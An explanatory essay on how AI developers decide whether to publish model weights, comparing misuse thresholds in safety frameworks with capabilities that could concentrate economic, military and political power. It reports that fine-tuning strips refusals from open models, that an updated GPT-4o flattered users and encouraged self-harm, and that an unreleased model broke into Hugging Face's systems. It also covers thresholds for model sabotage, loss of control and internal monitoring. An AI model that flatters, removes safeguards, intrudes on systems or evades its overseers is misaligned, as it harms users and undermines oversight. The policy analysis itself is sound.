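# Misuse thresholds for releasing AI models and the capabilities that confer power

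## Open weights, release thresholds and the kinds of power at stake

An open-weight AI model is one whose learned parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Before releasing a model's weights, developers mainly ask whether it would help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack, and they may keep the weights private if it would. Many people value open weights because they prevent a few companies or governments from being the only holders of the best AI. The capabilities that could give a company or government that much power, such as doing AI research, doing office work in bulk and persuading people, are largely different from the ones attack tests measure. Withholding a model to prevent misuse therefore also affects the distribution of power, and the size of that effect depends on which capabilities AI develops first.

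### Weights and hosted models

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a much smaller program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights, and it is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, so publishing them gives the result of that spending to anyone with the hardware to run the model.

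With a hosted model the weights stay on servers the developer controls. Users send requests through an app or a programming interface and receive answers. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on the customer's own examples, without ever handing over the weights. A developer can thus withhold weights and still sell access to millions of people. (The press often calls open-weight models "open source", but most of their developers keep the training data and training code to themselves.)

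A developer that hosts its model can filter requests and replies, check who its customers are, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts. Publishing the weights removes nearly all of these controls. A user who runs the model at home can delete the filters. Refusals trained into the model itself are somewhat harder to remove, but fine-tuning can do it, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that thousands of published text models have been fine-tuned for this purpose. In their view, enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, and protective training can at most make the work laborious. The developer will not see this happen, because it has no way to monitor a private machine.

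A developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases of 2025. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI put the old version back. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Hosting sites can delete their copies of a published model, which stops casual users, but anyone who has saved the file can keep using it and pass it on.

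Events in June 2026 showed how quickly hosted access can end. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. Willison (2026), a software developer who had a script polling the service, lost access at 9:59 that evening. The government lifted the order about three weeks later but kept the option of reimposing it (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). No order could have cut off access to weights already on other people's computers. Whether this favors open weights depends on which worries one more, misuse by users or the power to order a shutdown.

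### Thresholds, uplift and marginal risk

A release threshold is a level of capability, fixed in advance, at which a developer changes how it releases a model. Before releasing gpt-oss, for example, OpenAI fine-tuned copies of the model as an attacker might, to draw out any dangerous abilities it could. Bengio and colleagues report that these copies stayed below the level that OpenAI's policy classes as "high" capability. The company then published the weights. If the copies had reached that level, filters and account checks could not have compensated for the added risk of publishing the weights.

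The same test result can lead to different decisions for hosted and open models. During 2025, several companies could not rule out that a new model would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, but they released the models anyway as hosted services with additional safeguards. Developers releasing open weights do not have this option. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the Chinese developer Z.AI with the safety organisation Concordia AI, therefore recommends lower capability triggers for open models than for hosted ones. If developers follow that advice, they could still offer hosted access to some models that are too capable to release as open weights.

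Two measures recur in these decisions. *Uplift* is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a task, compared with the tools that person would otherwise have. *Marginal risk* is the risk a release adds beyond what available models and other tools already pose. An example with invented numbers shows how the two can differ. If a novice has a 2 percent chance of completing a dangerous laboratory procedure with textbooks and a search engine, and a 10 percent chance with a new model, the model's uplift over those tools is eight percentage points. But if another company published a model last month that already gives the novice a 9 percent chance, the new release adds only one point. Its marginal risk is then small, even though the model is just as capable.

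According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* (2026), gpt-oss, which anyone can download, scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical know-how and troubleshooting in biology. But DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, both already open, scored about the same as gpt-oss.

A well-known weakness of using marginal risk as a guide is that it can miss risk that builds up over successive releases. In the invented example, ten releases that each add one percentage point would take the novice from 9 to 19 percent, though each would have looked acceptable on its own. Bengio and colleagues warn about this accumulation and add that the marginal risk of a release is hard to estimate.

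### Open weights as a check

The argument that open weights restrain the powerful starts from the premise that the power an AI system gives its owner over other people depends on what those people can run. A company with a model that does the work of a thousand analysts has a large advantage if nobody else has a model, but it loses most of that advantage if everybody else can download one nearly as good.

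Companies make the commercial version of this case. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter also signed by Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and well over a hundred other firms, argues that open weights keep the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". It adds that customers who hold the weights don't depend on one supplier, and that relying on a handful of closed models would create single points of failure. It concedes that developers can't control a model once they release it. Governments also worry about dependence. Sobhan reported that, after the June order, some European lawmakers described Washington's ability to shut off access as a "kill switch" and saw it as a reason for the European Union to secure its own AI.

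Tse and colleagues write mainly about misuse, but they say one benefit of openness is that it spreads power, giving more countries, firms and researchers a say in how AI develops. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly says that open models let people do AI research without relying on a few rich companies. It adds that many of those people lack the computing power to do much with the models they download.

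That catch matters more as models grow. Stead and Hobbs write in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A published model that needs a data centre to run at scale helps a mid-sized country or a rival company a good deal more than it helps a citizens' group. Publishing a model also does nothing about a stronger one that stays secret. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this point in July 2026 in a statement of Anthropic's position on open-weight models. He worries most about an authoritarian government that trains a superior model and uses it for permanent military superiority or for repression, and in his view it doesn't matter whether that government also publishes weights. Open weights are therefore at best a partial check, useful only while the published models stay fairly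 close to the best.

### Economic, military and political power

Stead and Hobbs, borrowing from Max Weber, define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants, even when others resist. AI could provide this power in three main ways.

**Economic power** would come from models that do professional work cheaply and with little supervision, in as many copies as the owner can afford to run. Large projects have so far needed large workforces. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. With enough capable AI, a small group could attempt projects of that size, and the income that now goes to workers would go to whoever owns the systems.

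In the extreme case, a country or company outgrows the rest of the world. 80,000 Hours notes that no country today earns more than a quarter of world output. To go from a quarter to 99 percent, a country's output relative to everyone else's has to rise from 1:3 to 99:1, or about 300-fold. If that ratio grows by 10 percent a year, this takes about 60 years; at 50 percent a year, it takes 14. These figures assume that nobody catches up in the meantime. 80,000 Hours calls the scenario speculative and ties it to a monopoly on the best AI, which publishing a comparable model would end.

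Automated AI research, in which AI systems do a large share of the work of developing better AI systems, is the most likely source of such a monopoly. The first developer to achieve it could use its models to build better models, repeat the process, and widen its lead over competitors who started only slightly behind. This feedback loop may turn out to be weak, or stop early enough for competitors to catch up. If it is strong, it would also add to the other two kinds of power, because the developer could use its far better models for any purpose.

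**Military and intelligence power** would come from more specific abilities: autonomous weapons, analysis of intercepted data on a scale no human staff could manage, and breaking into other states' computer systems. Breaking into computers is the only one of these that developers routinely test for as misuse. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to prevail over all rivals combined. Stead and Hobbs describe one as AI-enabled military and intelligence capability sufficient to neutralise adversaries' deterrents and defences. A state could have the best drones in the world and still fall well short of this if its rivals' nuclear weapons deterred it.

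**Political power** could come from persuasion. 80,000 Hours imagines a lobbying campaign that tailors arguments, money and AI help with re-election to each member of Congress. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* lists propaganda personalised over years as a tool of repression. Stead and Hobbs treat control over what people know and believe as a separate form of power, but its main use would be political. It is uncertain how well any of this would work. People may already resist manipulation fairly well, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that AI may not be much better than human persuaders.

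The other political route is to replace the people rulers depend on rather than persuade them. Rulers have always needed soldiers to obey, officials to administer and workers to produce taxable goods, and they bargain with these people largely because these people can refuse. Stead and Hobbs call the loss of this ability to refuse "human redundancy". It would take AI that is loyal to whoever commands it and reliable enough to do the work of a police force, a ministry or an army, which is a more mundane capability than superhuman persuasion. Strikes would put little pressure on a government with such AI. Open weights help less against this than against an economic monopoly, because a citizen with a good model at home still has no labour that the state needs.

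### Three possible orders of events

If models keep improving and developers keep applying misuse thresholds, developers that now publish weights would stop at some level of capability. That level could be lower or higher than the one at which models would give their holders a large advantage of one of the kinds above.

If developers stop releasing weights well before models matter for power, open models would no longer act as a check by the time one is needed. The last open models would still be useful for ordinary work and would hold down its price, but they would lack the capabilities that confer power. Everyone outside a few companies and governments would depend on hosted access to those capabilities, on terms that the host or its government could change quickly.

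If models reach the misuse threshold for withholding their weights at about the same time as they gain capabilities that confer power, small details could determine who has those capabilities. Examples include the wording of the threshold, the length of a testing period, or one company publishing a month before another stops. A single open release could make such a capability permanently and widely available, while withholding the release could leave it with the developer.

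If developers keep releasing weights until well after models begin to matter for power, open weights act as a check on whoever first gains an advantage. Competitors and smaller states could run comparable models if they had the chips, but so could hostile governments, and nobody could take the models back from them. The check would still be temporary, because hosted models would keep improving after developers stopped releasing weights.

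Developers might stop publishing model weights before AI shifts some kinds of power but after it shifts others. For example, they might stop after cheap AI office work has begun to shift economic power, but long before AI could replace an army. Each developer also sets its own threshold, so a company that withholds its weights keeps a capability out of circulation only if everyone else who has that capability withholds it too.

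## What developers' release rules measure

What developers test for partly determines whether they stop publishing weights before or after their models can confer power. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have each published a safety framework, a policy that lists which capabilities trigger which safeguards. All four set thresholds for help with biological or chemical weapons, and all but Anthropic set one for cyberattacks. The frameworks also cover some of the capabilities that confer power. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have a threshold for automated AI research, and Google has one for manipulating people, but none of the four has one for doing office work in bulk.

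### The frameworks and their triggers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, the ninth since September 2023. It took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. The company was still applying it in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a new model had reached the framework's top level for cybersecurity. OpenAI is rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the plan in August, after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The changes that OpenAI described that month in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) concern monitoring, security and alignment (making models behave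 as their developers intend), but don't address persuasion or economic power.

Google published version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. Meta, known in AI for publishing model weights, issued its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025 and limited it to cybersecurity and to chemical and biological weapons.

The table gives the main thresholds and what each company says it will do itself. "Weight security" means protecting the weights from theft.

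| Developer and area | What the model could do | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: biology and chemistry, High | Give novices meaningful help in making known threats | Adds misuse safeguards before release; weight security |
| OpenAI: cybersecurity, High | Automate whole attacks on fairly well-defended targets, or find and exploit useful flaws | The same, plus safeguards against a misaligned model in large-scale internal use |
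| OpenAI: AI self-improvement, High | Help each OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Weight security |
| OpenAI: all three areas, Critical | Create a severe threat of a new kind | Halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic: known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training | Filters, access controls, weight security |
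| Anthropic: novel chemical and biological weapons | Stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists | Extends these protections to more uses; advises policymakers |
| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Reports on capabilities, tendencies and monitoring |
| Anthropic: automated research | Replace its research staff, or double the pace of AI progress | Security research, logging of AI development, alignment tests, outside review |
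| Google: weapons of mass destruction, cyber, manipulation | Enable severe harm through misuse | Weight security; a reviewed safety argument before external release |
| Google: machine-learning research | Weaken society's ability to manage AI risks | The same, and also before large-scale internal use |
| Meta: cyber, chemical and biological | Significantly help with a catastrophic attack (High) or uniquely enable one (Critical) | Withholds the model (High); stops development (Critical) |

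OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't name a level above which they will never publish weights, but the safeguards they require imply a limit. OpenAI describes three ways of protecting a model against malicious users: make it refuse and resist attempts to get around the refusals, monitor how people use it, or restrict it to people the company trusts. None of these remains effective once the weights are public, so OpenAI's rules would make it very hard to release a model at the High level in biology with open weights. The High level for self-improvement should have a similar effect, because OpenAI must then protect the weights from theft, which would be pointless if it published them.

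Google's rules are more flexible. Google normally asks for a stated level of security for model weights, but it will also accept an assessment that the benefits of publishing the weights exceed the risks. This exception applies to its misuse thresholds and its threshold for machine-learning research. Google would still have to judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model.

Both companies also consider what competitors have released. When Google judges a misuse risk, it considers whether similar public models have weak safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. It doesn't list this consideration for machine-learning research. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and keep its own protections stronger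 than the competitor's. That last condition makes the clause hard to use for open weights, because if the competitor had published its weights, OpenAI could hardly publish those of an equally capable model and still have stronger protections.

### Thresholds for automated AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closest to a test for power. It covers AI that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". Its examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now Anthropic evaluates only AI research, reasoning that current models are likely to be strong at it, that it is easier to assess than the other fields, and that faster AI progress could quickly bring on all the other threats.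 A model that transformed weapons design despite being mediocre at AI research would fit the wording of the threshold, but Anthropic's current evaluations aren't designed to detect it.

Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It will also consider the threshold met if AI progress speeds up dramatically, probably in part because of automated research. The speedup counts as dramatic if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect and twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the work. The trend must also look likely to lead to further acceleration.

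In the policy's example, the computing power used for training grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together increase effective scale 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, so effective scale would increase 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity might not achieve this, because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

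In July 2026, Anthropic narrowed this test so that steady or slowing overall progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. Anthropic explained that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, which a steady trend gives less reason to expect. That makes sense for predicting runaway growth, but the test can miss a large competitive advantage. Suppose good ideas become harder to find, so that yearly progress without AI tools would fall from 9-fold to 3-fold, but one company's private tools keep its progress at 9-fold. That company would pull ahead of an otherwise equal competitor by a factor of three each year, or 27 after three years, without meeting the acceleration test.

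The test is also hard to apply. Anthropic says the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize", and outsiders can disagree with its reading of the evidence. For instance, the independent evaluator METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

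OpenAI's test for extreme acceleration requires more speed than Anthropic's. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, which would then take about four weeks. Under Anthropic's illustrative rate of 9-fold progress per year, five years of progress in one would be a gain of about 59,000-fold, compared with 81-fold for two years of progress in one. The comparison is rough because the companies measure from different baselines, and a superhuman research agent could reach OpenAI's threshold before meeting the speed test.

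OpenAI's High level would come much earlier, when the model gives every researcher the equivalent of a good engineering assistant. At that point the framework requires only weight security. A commentary titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misaligned models. So a model could take over much of OpenAI's engineering work without triggering protections against sabotage of that work, unless it also reached the High level in cybersecurity. (OpenAI does list a report on such safeguards as a possible response when a High model can also carry out long tasks on its own.)

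Google measures research ability differently from misuse. In misuse tests, a developer must allow for attackers who try harder than its own testers to draw out a dangerous skill. Google doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into machine-learning research than it does, so it may rely on records of how much its models speed up its own work. This is reasonable for a model that stays on Google's servers. If Google published the weights, well-funded rival laboratories could fine-tune the model for research, and Google's records wouldn't show what those laboratories might achieve.

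The three companies give different reasons for watching automated research. Google worries that it could reduce society's ability to manage AI risks. OpenAI worries that new capabilities would arrive faster than its oversight could adapt, and that people could lose control of the system. Only Anthropic mentions the balance of power. All three respond by securing the model's weights, which makes it harder for a hostile state to steal the model and also keeps the capability with the company that developed it.

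### Controls on the people who hold the model

Anthropic goes further than the others in considering what the holder of such a model might do with it. It recommends that any developer at the automated-research threshold show that even malicious employees with the most access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. The developer would need a policy on internal use, and would have to divide or monitor access so that nobody, "up to and including the company's CEO", could get around the policy.

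This is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it alone. Earlier versions of the policy were stricter in form. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks everyone should do. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace.

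Anthropic's plans for itself include an "eyes on everything" system, which would keep records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or models. The company also plans ambitious research on defending its models' weights against the best-equipped attackers. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company finished building an automated system that looks for ways around its safeguards, and that it compared the system with outside testers working for rewards. This system is part of the plan for automated research, but the safeguards it tested were filters against biological weapons.

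Anthropic still commits to delaying in some circumstances. If it has, or will soon have, a model that meets the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. It makes no firm promise when several companies have similar capabilities and some have weak safety measures.

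Insider controls would help against a rogue executive or a small group planning to seize power with the company's models, but would do much less about a decision by the company itself. If Anthropic's leadership used automated research to outcompete every other firm while staying within the company's usage policy, the recommended controls would not stop it. The chief executive also has a say in whether the safeguards are good enough, because he or she makes the final decision on each of the company's regular Risk Reports with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an Anthropic oversight body, receive the decision afterwards. They must approve it only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose. Anthropic must also bring in outside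 reviewers if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information.

### OpenAI's five criteria and persuasion

OpenAI chooses which capabilities to track by asking five questions about the harm they could cause, and a capability must satisfy all five:

- The harm is *plausible*: OpenAI can identify a way for advanced AI to cause it.
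- It is *measurable*: tests of the capability closely track the potential for harm.
- It is *severe*: it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- It is *net new*: nobody could bring it about at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- It is *instantaneous or irremediable*: people would feel it at once, or nobody could feasibly prevent it once it was under way.

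Helping a novice make a biological weapon fits this list well, and OpenAI concluded that AI self-improvement fits too, because faster growth in AI capabilities could be hard to track and impossible to reverse. Economic dominance fits less well. A company whose models took over most professional work might injure nobody, and income that moves from workers to the company isn't "damage" in the ordinary sense. The change would also take years. A permanent monopoly is arguably irremediable, but OpenAI would still need a test that closely tracked the chance of one.

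OpenAI's first framework included persuasion as a category, with the Critical level set at content "strong enough to convince almost anyone to take action" against what they would naturally believe or want. OpenAI said it removed the category in version 2 because persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm and many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

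The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He agreed that many aspects of persuasion require a response from society, but denied that this excuses OpenAI from responding too. A model that met the old Critical definition would be alarming by almost any standard. OpenAI has a better case for models that are only as persuasive as a skilled campaigner, since campaigners already exist and the harm from any one message is small.

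The framework requires no persuasion test before release, and the measures meant to replace one depend on OpenAI hosting the model, which leaves a gap for open models.

Google's framework, by contrast, treats harmful manipulation as a form of misuse alongside weapons and cyberattacks. It covers models whose manipulative abilities someone could use to cause large-scale harm. A model that reaches the threshold needs the same kind of safety argument before release as one that could help with a weapon. The threshold applies to a capability that confers power, but it would not obviously cover a system that lobbied lawmakers effectively with honest arguments, even though such a system could also give its owner a great deal of political power.

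### The European and Californian lists

Governments have also begun to list AI risks. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide that developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

The Code requires developers of the most capable models to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; cyber offence; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation. California's list overlaps with the first three but omits manipulation. It covers models that give expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, that carry out cyberattacks or commit serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or that escape the control of their developer or user.

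California's law sets a much lower threshold for harm than OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The law covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, while the framework's threshold is thousands of people and hundreds of billions of dollars. But the law only covers harm from a single incident. A company that gradually came to dominate an economy, or a government that gradually stopped needing its citizens' cooperation, could do great harm without such an incident.

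OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet both sets of rules, puts the two lists into practice. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach. The newer document brings back manipulation as a category, including election interference and campaigns to undermine democratic processes, and describes its approach to it as exploratory. It sets no capability levels for manipulation, but defines three each for weapons, cyber offence and loss of control.

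OpenAI argues that monitoring a model after release may suit manipulation better than testing it beforehand, but such monitoring works only for hosted models. OpenAI treats AI self-improvement as a loss-of-control risk, one way that people might lose the ability to direct a model or shut it down. A company that automated its research and kept perfect control of the resulting models would avoid that risk, but it could still gain an enormous lead over everyone else.

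### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

OpenAI applied these rules to open weights when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. The *Preparedness Framework* treats publishing weights as a change that can make earlier safety findings out of date. It also calls for tests that match the access attackers will have. Attackers can fine-tune open weights, so OpenAI's researchers ran worst-case tests on fine-tuned copies of gpt-oss.

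They focused on biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it search the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges in a setting where it could write and run code. They then compared the trained models with OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had placed below its High level in both areas, and with open models from other developers.

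The modified gpt-oss performed worse than o3 overall. In biology it may have slightly outperformed existing open models, but not by enough for OpenAI to think that releasing it would substantially advance what attackers could do. The modified model also stayed below the High level, so both the absolute threshold and the assessment of marginal risk supported release. The decision would have been harder if gpt-oss had crossed the High level while adding little to what other open models could do.

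This was a more demanding test than asking the finished model dangerous questions and counting its refusals. It still estimated only what attackers could do with the training methods OpenAI tried. OpenAI says that any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities gives a lower bound on them, because people keep finding better techniques.

OpenAI also checked the ordinary version of gpt-oss for AI self-improvement and found it below the High level, but it didn't run a worst-case test by training the model to be as good as possible at AI research. The assessment also included no estimate of how persuasive a campaign could make the model or how much office work a company could hand over to it. These omissions probably made little difference in 2025, since hosted models were stronger and gpt-oss was far from replacing a research team. With a much stronger open model, a laboratory with plenty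 of computing power might gain more from fine-tuning it for research than a terrorist would from fine-tuning it for biology. A worst-case test limited to biology and cybersecurity would not measure the laboratory's gain.

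## The case for testing releases for misuse and handling power by other means

Developers' release tests focus on misuse, and some people who worry a great deal about AI-enabled power think that is correct. They think testing before release works well against a terrorist who downloads a model but poorly against a government or company that has built its own. Dario Amodei set out this position in Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open-weight models.

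US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, had just come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei opposed a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but would not stop attackers, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

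### Matching tools to dangers

Amodei worries most about an authoritarian government, most plausibly China's, building stronger AI than the United States has, and he considers it "irrelevant" whether that government publishes the weights. Rules about releases would not apply to a model that China trained in secret and gave only to its army for drones and its security ministry for surveillance, though such a model might be the most dangerous one.

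Amodei would fight this threat by limiting China's access to computing power. Models improve predictably as developers use more computing power to train them, a pattern called scaling laws. China makes few advanced chips, so Amodei argues that it can't overtake the United States without American ones. He wants Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he concedes that this would gain a few years at most, because China will eventually make its own chips. He thinks that in those years someone will probably build the first AI that outperforms the best human experts in most fields.

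Developers who are short of chips can use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another and takes much less computing power than training from scratch. Amodei says it can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the best American models, but not ahead of them. Many of the companies that distill American models also publish the weights of their own. He thinks publishing the weights matters far less than the companies' state backing, so he wants penalties for large-scale distillation rather than restrictions on open models.

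He ranks misuse and badly behaved models second. Openness does matter here, because nobody can monitor or recall published weights. He proposes mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. The tests would cover every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, from any country, and would exempt weaker models from start-ups and universities. An open model's results would then determine whether it is too dangerous to publish.

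A month earlier, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had described how such testing might work in the United States. Approved outside evaluators would test models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, and the government could block or reverse a release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. The proposal also covered automated research, on the grounds that it could speed up the other dangers. The government could block a model only for the risks listed in the proposal, and the law would need protections against political favouritism.

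The short list limits the regulator as well as the developers. If officials could block any model that might give its owner too much economic or political influence, they could easily find reasons to block a critic's model and approve a friend's. That would be harder if they had to determine whether a model helps novices grow a virus.

### Why misuse suits a test before release

Amodei worries about large organisations seizing power and small groups causing destruction. Seizing power requires becoming stronger than everyone else, so the main concern is the most powerful organisations. If attacking is easier than defending, destruction takes much less strength, and the number of possible attackers matters most.

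Suppose that 10,000 people would release a plague if they could, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding. The expected number of plagues is 0.01. If a published model raises each person's chance to one in a thousand, the expected number rises to 10, and millions of peaceful people having the same model does little to reduce it. Wide access can do much more to limit a company's power, because the company loses most of its advantage once its competitors can run the same model equally well.

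Biology is Amodei's main example of an area where attack is easier than defence. A virus spreads by itself, while a government has to detect it, develop vaccines and treatments, and get them to millions of people. The July statement calls that response a multi-year task even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and supply COVID-19 vaccines. Amodei is more hopeful about cyberattacks, where he thinks defenders might keep up with enough investment.

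Amodei argues that the people able to make a biological weapon have so far rarely wanted to. They tend to be highly trained, with stable careers and a lot to lose. A model that guided an average person through the process for weeks or months would give the ability to people who have the motive. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas, though that is less alarming if the original likelihood was tiny. Other barriers are weak too. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu.

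The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that few violent people would use this help. The work is slow, the attacker might catch the disease, and a plague is hard to aim at chosen victims. Amodei thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as one becomes widely possible. But he thinks the risk over several years, with millions of people able to try, is too serious to leave to luck.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, gives more general reasons for keeping safety frameworks narrow. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) says that frameworks are most useful for harms that AI makes appreciably more likely than existing tools do, that could be catastrophic, that have a credible cause, and that could be sudden or irreversible. These harms justify extra scrutiny, and sometimes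 a halt to development, because there may be no adequate warning and no time to respond. Companies have other policies for ordinary risks.

Misuse testing works best when developers can describe an attack in detail. Analysts start with an outcome, such as a moderately skilled group making a known chemical weapon, then list the tasks the group would have to do and identify those a model could help with. Testers then check whether the model can do those tasks. Tracing how a model could lead to the domination of an economy is much harder, because that outcome would also depend on who owned the model, what competitors had and how governments reacted.

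The Forum adds that governments of many kinds already acknowledge the dangers on its list, and that international law covers some of them. This matters for Amodei's proposal because he says testing must be global to work, so China would have to take part. He is generally sceptical of international cooperation on AI but thinks it might be possible here, since dictatorships don't want bioterrorism either. China would be much less likely to let outsiders assess whether its models could give it a military advantage.

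The suddenness of the harm is a less convincing reason to treat the two dangers differently. It distinguishes a plague from a company's gradual rise to dominance, but not from a coup. Amodei himself warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* of "a surprise seizure of power" that could happen very quickly or in secret. A better reason is that withholding a model affects the two dangers differently. Fewer people can make plagues if a developer withholds a model that would help them do it, but a developer that withholds a model that would let it dominate an industry still has the model.

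A more practical weakness is that the approach needs China's cooperation. If American rules block the release of a dangerous model, but a Chinese developer publishes a similar one a few months later, the rules have only delayed attackers by those months. The Next Web pointed out that Anthropic made a related argument in June, when the government restricted Anthropic's models. The company objected that other developers' models already offered the capability in question, so the order mainly penalised those who obeyed it. Amodei would answer that his tests apply to everyone, but that is true only if every country with capable developers adopts them.

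### Releasing models in tiers

After testing a model, a developer can release it partially instead of choosing between full release and none. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a research organisation in Brussels, proposed in *Beyond the Binary* that developers open a model only as far as they can show is safe. Most models would stay fully open. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but was valuable to science, its developer could let approved researchers download it, much as UK Biobank gives vetted scientists access to medical data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them its weights.

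The authors want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and tests with specialists in fields such as biology and chemical weapons. At present each developer decides for itself. They point out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 only as a hosted model and warned that it might help with weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so R1 wasn't necessarily as dangerous, but there was no common test to check.

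Tiered access would preserve some of what people value in open weights. A university could study a restricted model closely, and a laboratory could use it to develop vaccines. Tiered access would do less to spread power, because someone would still decide who was approved and could refuse a competitor or a foreign government. If approved users could download the model, a single leak would make it permanently public.

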